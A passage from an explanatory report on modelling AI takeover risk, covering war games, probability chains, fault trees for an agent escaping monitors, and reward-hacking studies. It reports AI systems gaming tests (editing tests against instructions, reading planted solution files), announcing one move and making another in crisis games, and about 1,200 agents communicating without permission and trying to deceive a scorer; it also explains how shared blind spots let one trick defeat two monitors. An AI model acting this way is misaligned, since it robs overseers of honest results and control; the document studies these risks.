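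The warning system Johnston sketches is meant to keep people out of danger rather than tell them how to escape it. It would divide AI development into green, orange and red zones. In the green zone, nearly all AI work is cooperative and the measurements are reliable. The orange zone is a buffer in which the risk is still low but people need to act. In the red zone, the measurements may be wrong, and Johnston doesn't claim the system would always detect that development had entered it.

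The hardest case is an AI system that behaves well while it waits for a rare chance to gain power. Johnston argues that such systems would struggle to grow in the green zone. If they could sabotage only one piece of safety research in 50, somebody would probably still make the discovery they wanted to prevent. The argument is reasonable if people start in the green zone, but critics who worry about hidden goals doubt that anyone could know that they do. Johnston says people would need other reasons to believe it.

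EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* answers a broader objection, that deception would ruin any simple model. It argues that a deceptive AI system can distort the measurements much more easily than it can change the underlying rates of leakage and self-propagation. But researchers estimate those rates from the same measurements, so the argument only helps if they find another way to estimate them.

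Johnston himself puts little weight on the forecasts because they depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The model is more useful for showing which of those numbers matter. Two people who disagree about whether AI will escape control may find that their underlying disagreement is about self-propagation, which researchers could study by checking whether bad behaviors pass from one generation of AI to the next.

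### Players in a race

Such a model needs a source for every rate, and nobody has a rate for how a president would react to a rogue AI system. Researchers therefore ask people to play the part. The longest-running exercise is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build powerful AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years.

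Players usually form four teams, which represent leading technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes how the rules have changed since 2018. At first players could attempt anything, in public or in secret, and an expert decided what happened. Later versions fixed each team's powers, resources and research options, and added rules for random events. These changes made the games easier to compare but limited what players could invent.

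Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the companies usually ended up racing each other. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in private. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI.

Both patterns could leave people little time. A government that relies on a company's reassurances may learn of a problem only when the company can no longer hide it, and a rival that fears losing has a reason to act before it understands the situation. But the evidence comes from the organisers' impressions, and people may take bigger risks in a game than they would if real lives were at stake.

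The game also gives little evidence about how fast people could lose control. Each turn in the early version represented two years, so the whole crisis over Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would fit within a single turn. Play usually continued until someone built radically transformative AI.

The AI Futures Project's exercise moves much faster. It begins in April 2027 of that story, when an American company has just built an AI system that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. Players take the roles of governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. One group that ran its own version let a month pass for every ten minutes of play.

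*AI 2027* was developed using roughly 25 of these games, which helped test whether someone in the president's position would make the choice the plot required. But the games and the scenario share many assumptions about how quickly AI improves, so they are not separate evidence for a fast takeover.

Players' creative ideas also create a practical problem in these games. One participant in an exercise lasting more than six hours wished that the simulation could respond to such ideas accurately. Instead, the organiser had to decide quickly whether each idea worked. If someone playing an AI system tries to deceive a general, for example, the result depends on how gullible the organiser thinks generals are.

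### A cyberattack with no known author

RAND's exercises are about government crises rather than the race to build AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 11 to 14 per run. Seven were current or former senior American officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts. All played members of the committee that advises the president on national security.

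Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, power systems and water supplies has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents acting outside anyone's control carried out the attacks. The agents have by then spread through computer networks worldwide and started taking over factories.

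In all four runs, players spent much of the first turn discussing who was to blame for the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition. If it was a rogue AI system, they needed China's help at once to close down networks before the agents spread further, which would be hard to combine with mobilising against China.

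The players faced a form of strategic surprise in which they knew they were under attack, but the most natural response to one possible attacker would help another. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

In the second turn, players wanted to shut down dangerous machines without switching off everything else, but they didn't know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could do it. They considered counterattacks ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks the group needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed what the public should do and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

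The week of ignorance was scripted, so these exercises aren't evidence that an AI attack would go unrecognised for that long. No one played the AI agents, which never communicated and could not react to the players' choices. The exercises are better evidence that officials would lack a plan. Even people with years of experience in government had none ready for an attacker that wasn't a country or a group of people, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

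Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players might have tools that quickly identify the attacker. Comparing the two sets of runs would show how much it helps to identify the attacker earlier, which discussion after a single exercise cannot show.

### Games between language models

Researchers can also have AI systems play, which makes it easy to repeat a game many times. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulated international crises. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional countries. All five models escalated conflicts to some degree, often in sudden jumps that the researchers found hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

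In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer language models play against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Each side announced what it intended to do before it acted. The models sometimes announced one thing and did another, which would have caught an opponent who believed them unprepared.

These studies show that AI systems can surprise the people who set up a game, but they don't show that the systems want power. A language model told to lead a country in a crisis is playing a role it may have learned from stories and history books about wars. It may also escalate because nothing real is at stake. The games are a better guide to what could go wrong if a government took military advice from such a system than to whether AI systems want power.

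### Rules without inventors, inventors without genius

In EleutherAI's equations, an uncooperative AI system can get steadily better at evading detection, but it can't invent something that suddenly makes a whole class of monitors useless. EleutherAI roughly approximated such inventions by letting leakage and self-propagation rise and fall over time, as they might if someone found a new way to spread misbehaviour and developers later blocked it. The proportion of paths that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 25% and 29% with moderate variation, and to between 20% and 27% with strong variation. Good luck doesn't fully offset bad luck, because it provides only temporary safety, while a run of bad luck can cause a permanent loss of control.

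That calculation includes the effect of inventions but not the inventions themselves. Human players can think of inventions, and can lie, panic, change sides or use a rule in a way its designer never expected. But they can't play a character more intelligent than they are. When Leela played Nakamura without one of its own rooks, it could choose moves that its makers could not have found. A person playing the part of a superintelligence has to find every move without help, and an organiser no cleverer than the players has to judge whether it works.

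A game is more informative if the AI system wins than if the humans keep control, since the person playing the AI system may have lost only by missing a winning move. If that person wins, a more intelligent player in the same position should have been able to win too, so long as the organiser was right about which moves would work.

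## Breaking a catastrophe into steps with probabilities

A simulation can show how people might lose control to AI, but a few dozen games can't establish how likely that is. Risk analysts try to estimate the probability by splitting a catastrophe into steps, judging how likely each step is, and combining those probabilities. Engineers have studied nuclear reactors this way since the 1970s, and some of the most quoted figures about AI risk now come from the same method.

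### Six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

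His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
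| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may lead people to take precautions |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | People may contain the damage |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The systems may create a good future anyway |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

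or about 5%. The sixth premise is a judgement about how bad disempowerment would be. Without it, the probability of disempowerment alone is 5.4%.

Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge because it compares two kinds of system that nobody has built. He also treated the fifth as uncertain, since a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than everyone on Earth losing power. He noted that people have held back from some technologies that once looked irresistible, such as human cloning.

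In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but his note gives no new figures for the six premises.

Fairly small changes can move the total that far. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the total would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 2%. Yet few people could say with confidence whether the third premise, for example, deserves 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high estimates, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

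The total also depends on when the estimate is made. Someone who now considers the first premise certain would get about 8% without changing any other figure, and about 10% if they considered the second certain too.

### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that such calculations can commit what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are often reluctant to call anything 99% certain, so each extra step tends to lower the overall probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% would put a chain of ten steps at 35% at most, and one of 20 steps at 12% at most, even if every step were practically guaranteed.

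People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. The fifth premise applies to a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, despite every precaution. Governments in that world have presumably handled AI badly for years, so they may be worse at stopping the next failure than today's governments seem likely to be. Anyone who pictures today's governments instead will estimate too low a probability.

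Carlsmith accepted that both biases were possible. He replied that using fewer steps can cause the opposite mistake, since a single question such as "Will AI disempower humanity?" may hide how many things have to happen first. A flaw in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes require many conditions.

He also tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak support for the first estimate, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately kept his answers consistent. A better test would give the long version to one group of people and the short version to another.

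Carlsmith had two further doubts that rearranging the steps would not remove. The whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thought visions of this kind usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were also friends and colleagues who already worried about AI, and he suspected that this had influenced him.

### More than one route to doom

Carlsmith's premises form a single chain. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a tree with two routes to disaster. *P(doom)* is an informal name for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and here it includes permanent disempowerment. They write it as

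p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the probability that someone builds AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people, and p₂ is the probability that such AI then takes over the most important decisions. On the first route, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, which has probability p₃. On the second, its goals are good at first but circumstances change, and with probability p₄ nobody can correct them. For example, rapid growth might cause a form of pollution whose dangers nobody knew about when the AI took charge.

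If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. An analyst who considered only the first route would miss a third of the risk.

Two people can also reach almost the same total for very different reasons. Suppose one gives every step a 50% probability, while the other is certain that such AI will arrive but gives only 30% to a takeover, 30% to bad goals and 50% to goals that nobody can correct. Their totals are 18.75% and 19.5%. If such AI arrived tomorrow, the first person's estimate would double to 37.5%, while the second person's wouldn't change.

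Growiec and Prettner chose inputs that roughly reproduce well-known people's published estimates of p(doom), which range from under 0.01% to over 95%. They supplied the inputs themselves as illustrations because they knew of nobody who had asked experts for the separate probabilities. The match therefore shows that the same four questions can lead to almost any answer, and it isn't evidence for the tree.

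### Four tools and one escape

Engineers have more elaborate tools for combining steps, including *fault trees* and *event trees*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study (1975) was the first large-scale use of these two.

A made-up example shows how these tools work. A company uses an AI agent to write software. A second AI system, the monitor, watches what the agent does, and a third, the gatekeeper, checks everything that leaves the company's network. The disaster is that a copy of the agent runs outside the company and nobody finds it in time.

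A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to its causes. Analysts join causes with "and" when the outcome requires all of them and with "or" when any one is enough. Here, a copy has to get out and staff have to miss it. A copy could get out if the agent sends one while both safeguards fail, or if an employee uploads one to the wrong place.

Suppose the agent has a 20% chance each year of trying to send out a copy, and both safeguards fail in 1% of attempts. The yearly probability that a copy escapes this way is 0.2%. If the yearly probability that an employee's mistake lets a copy out is 0.3%, the total chance of an escape is about 0.5% a year. If staff miss half of the escaped copies, the yearly probability of the disaster is about 0.25%.

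An event tree runs forward from a first failure, in this case an attempt by the agent to send out a copy. Suppose each safeguard stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. Out of 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch 900 and the gatekeeper would block another 90. Ten copies would get out, and staff would find five of them. Unlike the fault tree, the event tree shows what people would see along the way. Staff would probably have plenty of warning, because there would be 990 blocked attempts for every ten escapes.

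### When two safeguards fail together

The 1% in that example comes from multiplying two 10% failure rates. This is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that the gatekeeper is no more likely to fail when the monitor fails.

But if the company built both safeguards from the same AI model, a trick that fools one may also fool the other. In the worst case, they always fail on the same attempts, so both fail 10% of the time and the second safeguard adds nothing.

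Nuclear engineers learned about shared causes from an accident. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire. The fire burned through the cables of several safety systems meant to back one another up. Operators managed to cool the reactors by other means.

A *Bayesian network* lets analysts include shared causes. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities for each effect given its causes. In the example, one arrow would run from "the agent has found a shared blind spot" to the monitor and another to the gatekeeper. Suppose that this is true of 10% of attempts, and that each safeguard then fails 55% of the time, compared with 5% otherwise. Each still fails in 10% of all attempts:

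0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10

But the probability that both fail is

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325

or more than three times the independent figure.

| How the safeguards fail | Both fail | Yearly probability of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 0.25% |
| With a partly shared blind spot | 3.25% | 0.48% |
| Always together | 10% | 1.1% |

Testing each safeguard separately would show a failure rate of 10% in all three rows. Telling the rows apart would require testing both safeguards on the same attempts. A company could get the rate at which both fail below 1% by choosing safeguards that work in different ways, so that one tends to catch what the other misses.

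The network can also be used to update estimates after a failure. When the monitor misses an attempt, the probability that the agent has found a shared blind spot rises from 10% to 55%, and the probability that the gatekeeper will also fail rises from 10% to 32.5%. Staff who assumed the safeguards were independent would wrongly leave the gatekeeper's probability of failure at 10%.

### Showing the spread

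The example so far has used exact numbers, but nobody would know them so precisely. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, such as EleutherAI's, analysts run a model many times with randomly drawn values and look at the range of results.

Suppose that the safeguards do fail independently, but experts don't know whether each one fails 2% or 18% of the time and consider both equally likely. In about a quarter of the runs, both safeguards have the 2% rate and fail together on 0.04% of attempts. In about half, one has the 2% rate and the other has the 18% rate, and they fail together on 0.36% of attempts. In the last quarter, both have the 18% rate and fail together on 3.24% of attempts. The average is still 1%, but three-quarters of the runs are well below it and the rest are more than three times as high.

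The simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about which numbers vary together. If the safeguards are similar enough to be good or bad together, the average rises to 1.64%, even though the estimates for each safeguard haven't changed. Carlsmith also tried drawing the probabilities of his premises from ranges, which narrowed the spread of his results somewhat, but he warned that this missed some of the connections between premises.

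### What analysts have built so far

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published a general method for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break them into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators such as test scores, ask experts how much an AI system with a given score would change each part, and combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. For an attack by people using AI, the yearly harm is

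attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of these by half, the harm would be about five times as high.

The group tested the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts to estimate the numbers for one kind, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. AI systems playing experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. They predicted less additional risk than the humans did and gave narrower ranges.

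In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. But Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions yet. They published the numbers mainly so other experts could say which ones they disagreed with.

Cybercrime is easier to model than an AI takeover because analysts can start from records of attacks that people carried out without AI, while a takeover has no such baseline. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover loss of control, but they don't claim that it suits diffuse risks, such as labour market disruption, that build up through cascading effects. Much of gradual disempowerment would be this kind of risk.

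Some researchers map the steps without giving them probabilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws flowcharts for six kinds of risk, including both sudden and gradual loss of control. Each flowchart runs from a source of danger through an event to its consequences. Chin wants to find points where someone could intervene, and a flowchart can help with that even if nobody knows how likely each step is.

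Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction at all. They describe pathways to a catastrophe and the barriers that might block them, and object to any universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access. A system with almost no autonomy would look almost harmless in such a formula, although people could still use it to do terrible damage. It is also hard to judge the total risk from one blocked pathway if another remains open or if the same weakness affects several barriers.

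Sienicki and Sienicki object to using a single formula for every kind of catastrophe. Their objection is less of a problem for Carlsmith, who stated that his premises cover only one kind. But readers who quote his 5% as the risk from AI in general make the mistake that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

### Problems without solutions yet

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Researchers do not agree on which tool suits which risk. Most current models assume that their numbers are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system good at one step of an attack will probably be good at the others too. Touzet and colleagues had made a similar complaint about published estimates.

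Including the connections between a model's uncertain numbers quickly becomes laborious. Five numbers form ten pairs that might be related, and ten numbers form 45. Experts would have to judge each pair with very little data, so a more realistic model may not be more accurate.

Accounts of gradual disempowerment contain many feedback loops, which an ordinary Bayesian network can't include. Most models also describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other.

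Workshop participants also discussed replacing scarce human experts with AI systems. This is cheap, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular, because AI systems would be helping to assess themselves. A system capable enough to recognise what the questions were for might give answers that suited it.

No one can check the final estimates against real outcomes. Insurers can compare their flood models with records of past floods, but there is no record of AI takeovers, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Analysts can still vary each input to see how much the result changes, though this does not show that the model is right.

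### The branches nobody drew

Even if all its probabilities are correct, a tree includes only the routes its creators thought of. In the example of the escaped agent, a contractor might take home a computer with a copy of the agent on it. The tree has no branch for that, which in effect gives it a probability of zero. Such omissions matter more for AI than for a reactor, because engineers know a reactor's parts and their purposes in advance. They matter even more if a capable system might use a strategy that no person has considered.

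Many analysts therefore call their result a lower bound. Carlsmith did, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises, although he called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". The adjustment covered only other ways for AI systems to seek power, so misuse by people would add to the risk. Growiec and Prettner likewise say that the total risk must be higher than the estimate from their tree, which leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

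A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable. If a model that omits some routes to catastrophe still gives a risk of 5%, and a government would accept only 1%, the government has reason to act. If the model gives 0.1%, the government can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, because the omitted routes might add any amount.

Another approach is to add a branch called "everything else", much as Kokotajlo added a ninth scenario for whatever he had missed. But people are bad at judging how likely that branch is. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Some people saw a version without several of the main branches. They should have moved all of the missing branches' probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics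 made the same mistake, overlooking causes as familiar as the ignition, so people who study AI takeovers could easily overlook less familiar ones.

Analysts can also search for risks more systematically. Murray and colleagues combine lists of attackers, targets and methods, and Chin sorts risks by seven characteristics, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether people or AI systems cause it. Combining categories in this way can reveal a case nobody had thought of, but not one that depends on a category missing from the list.

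Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different structures. If the results differ, analysts learn which assumptions matter. The same safeguard may still reduce risk the most across models with very different estimates of total risk, which could be enough for a company deciding where to spend its money. Such agreement is weaker evidence about the total risk, since all the modellers may have missed the same route to catastrophe.

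Analysts can partly check whether their tree is complete by seeing whether it already contained the route each real incident took. If four incidents in ten followed routes that weren't there, the tree would clearly be missing a lot. But companies don't report every failure, and a takeover might follow a route that no smaller incident had revealed.

Touzet and colleagues looked at five other industries, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against outcomes they consider unacceptable. Unlike such a list, a guarantee can cover routes nobody has imagined. If a computer has no network connection, for instance, nobody has to list every way an AI system might send a copy of itself over the network. But companies want their AI agents online, where they are most useful, and developers don't yet understand the inner workings of these systems well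 enough to guarantee how they will behave there.

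## Unforeseen behaviour in tests and in real incidents

A fault tree includes only the routes to disaster that analysts thought of, so they need to know how often AI systems do things nobody foresaw. A system may succeed at something its predecessors could hardly do, or reach its goal in a way nobody intended. Researchers study both kinds of surprise in controlled tests, and in 2026 AI systems also surprised their makers by breaking into real companies' computers.

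### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger language models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong in simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored much higher. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, testing one model would give little warning of what a larger one could do.

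Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and his colleagues instead measured how far GPT-3's answers to sums were from the correct ones, they found steady improvement rather than a jump.

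Suppose, for example, that a calculation has ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets the whole calculation right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

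Raising accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% adds less than three percentage points to the final score. A similar improvement, from 80% to 99%, adds 80 points. On a test with 100 such calculations, the 50% model would usually score zero, so its makers couldn't tell it apart from a model that couldn't do arithmetic at all.

The explanation by Schaeffer and his colleagues doesn't make the jumps harmless. People usually need the whole answer to be right, and a cyberattack with ten necessary steps also fails if any one of them does. Improvement on single steps can serve as a warning only if someone measures those steps, which requires knowing beforehand what they are.

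Newer tests show how quickly an all-or-nothing score can rise. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI system had solved.

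That rise could have happened without a jump. The odds of solving a problem, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, went from about 0.05 to about 41 in 14 months. If the odds grew at a constant rate, they multiplied by about 1.6 each month, and the score went from 20% to 80% in just under six months. Anyone who checked once a year would have seen AI fail nearly the whole test and then pass nearly all of it. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the old version may have marked some correct answers as wrong.

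A model's score can also jump when only the software around it changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5% in March 2026 and about 30% in July. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. It got 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

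The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models. The gap between the scores matters more to someone worried about surprise, because a company could test a model, find it safe and release it, and a customer could then make it much more capable by writing better software around it.

On 6 October, OpenAI surprised mathematicians by publishing 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many included computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The sudden publication doesn't necessarily mean that the model improved suddenly. OpenAI's staff may have watched it improve for months, whereas people outside the company saw all the results at once.

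### Tests that invite cheating

Specification gaming is common in programming, where researchers usually call it *reward hacking*. An AI system given a task and some automatic tests may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task. This is hard to measure because a shortcut and a clever solution can look alike.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test required it to reject 7. They told the AI systems to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so any system that passed the tests had cheated.

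GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version, where one expected answer was wrong, and on 54% in another, where the tests also contradicted each other. On a set of simpler problems, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some systems edited the tests after being told not to. Others defeated the purpose of that instruction without editing the tests, by writing functions that counted how often a test had called them and changed their answers based on the count.

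Stricter wording in the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of tasks. Zhong and colleagues also gave the systems a way to stop and ask for human help. On the contradictory tests, this reduced the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Those instructions worked because the people who wrote them knew what kind of cheating to expect. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, examined what happens when designers know less about the cheating to expect. They added a folder containing the solution and the hidden tests to each of 89 programming tasks, as if someone had left it there by mistake, and recorded whether the agent opened the files. Five AI systems tried the tasks with five levels of warning. The table gives the percentage of runs in which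 each system used the folder.

| Warning | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any unintended way of solving the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
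| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the systems, but Gemini used the folder more often with it than with no warning. Specific warnings worked much better, but designers can only warn about shortcuts they already know about. Roth and colleagues therefore consider the general warning the most realistic case. In one run with an explicit ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction not to read the files didn't forbid running them.

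The figures from runs without a warning probably overstate dishonesty, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't tell anyone to keep out. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told its user that it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it. But Roth and colleagues could detect only the shortcuts they had planted, so the systems may have found others.

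Cheating rates also vary widely between tests. Roth and colleagues gave four of their five systems the *ImpossibleBench* tasks, and all four cheated on at least 78% of them. On a third test, EvilGenie, none cheated on more than 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted folders and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such studies, warns against pooling their results into one rate.

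A reassuring result on one test doesn't reliably predict the result of another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that its developers had fixed the cheating that users had reported in earlier Claude models. Yet the newer Claude Opus 5 opened the planted folder in almost a third of its runs without a warning. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted shortcuts in games, likewise found that a model's cheating in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another.

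Systems cheated more on harder tasks in the tests by Roth and colleagues, and more of the eight models in *Coding or Cheating?* cheated when the tasks were harder. If people give AI systems harder work as the systems improve, cheating may persist even if the systems can do the old tasks honestly.

### Steady aims or erratic mistakes?

An AI system that does something unintended may be pursuing the wrong goal or acting without any consistent goal. The difference matters because a takeover would probably require many actions that all serve the same aim.

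Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI systems the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. They defined *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

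Suppose the correct answer is 100. A system that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0%. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal would look like this. A system that alternates between 90 and 110 has no bias and a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 100%. A system that alternates between 100 and 120 has a bias² of 100 and a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 50%.

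Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the systems reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

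Critics answered that incoherence is only the share of a system's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the system becomes far more effective. If bias² fell from 100 to 1 and variance from 100 to 9, incoherence would rise from 50% to 90% even though total error fell by 95%, and the system could still carry out a long plan.

The result also doesn't cover reward hacking well. The tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues thought their systems' training had not significantly rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, more capable systems will fail mainly by pursuing it consistently. They also found that averaging several attempts made answers less erratic. An agent acting in the world usually can't go back and average its actions, but agents that check one another's work might get some of the same benefit. In July 2026,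 more than a thousand agents started checking one another's work without permission.

### Seven hundred agents attack a company

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI systems can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a *flag*. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without the internet, so they weren't supposed to be able to reach Hugging Face's website, where people share AI models and data.

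Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Some tasks had no solution because an attacker couldn't make use of the weakness in the program. Unlike the systems that Zhong and colleagues allowed to ask for help, these agents had no safe way to give up.

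On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. More than 50 others joined within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers wrote the report with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

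Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation reports that the agents took four hours to find a way to work out the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting the flags. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found each flag. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this check, which wasn't in OpenAI's version of the test.

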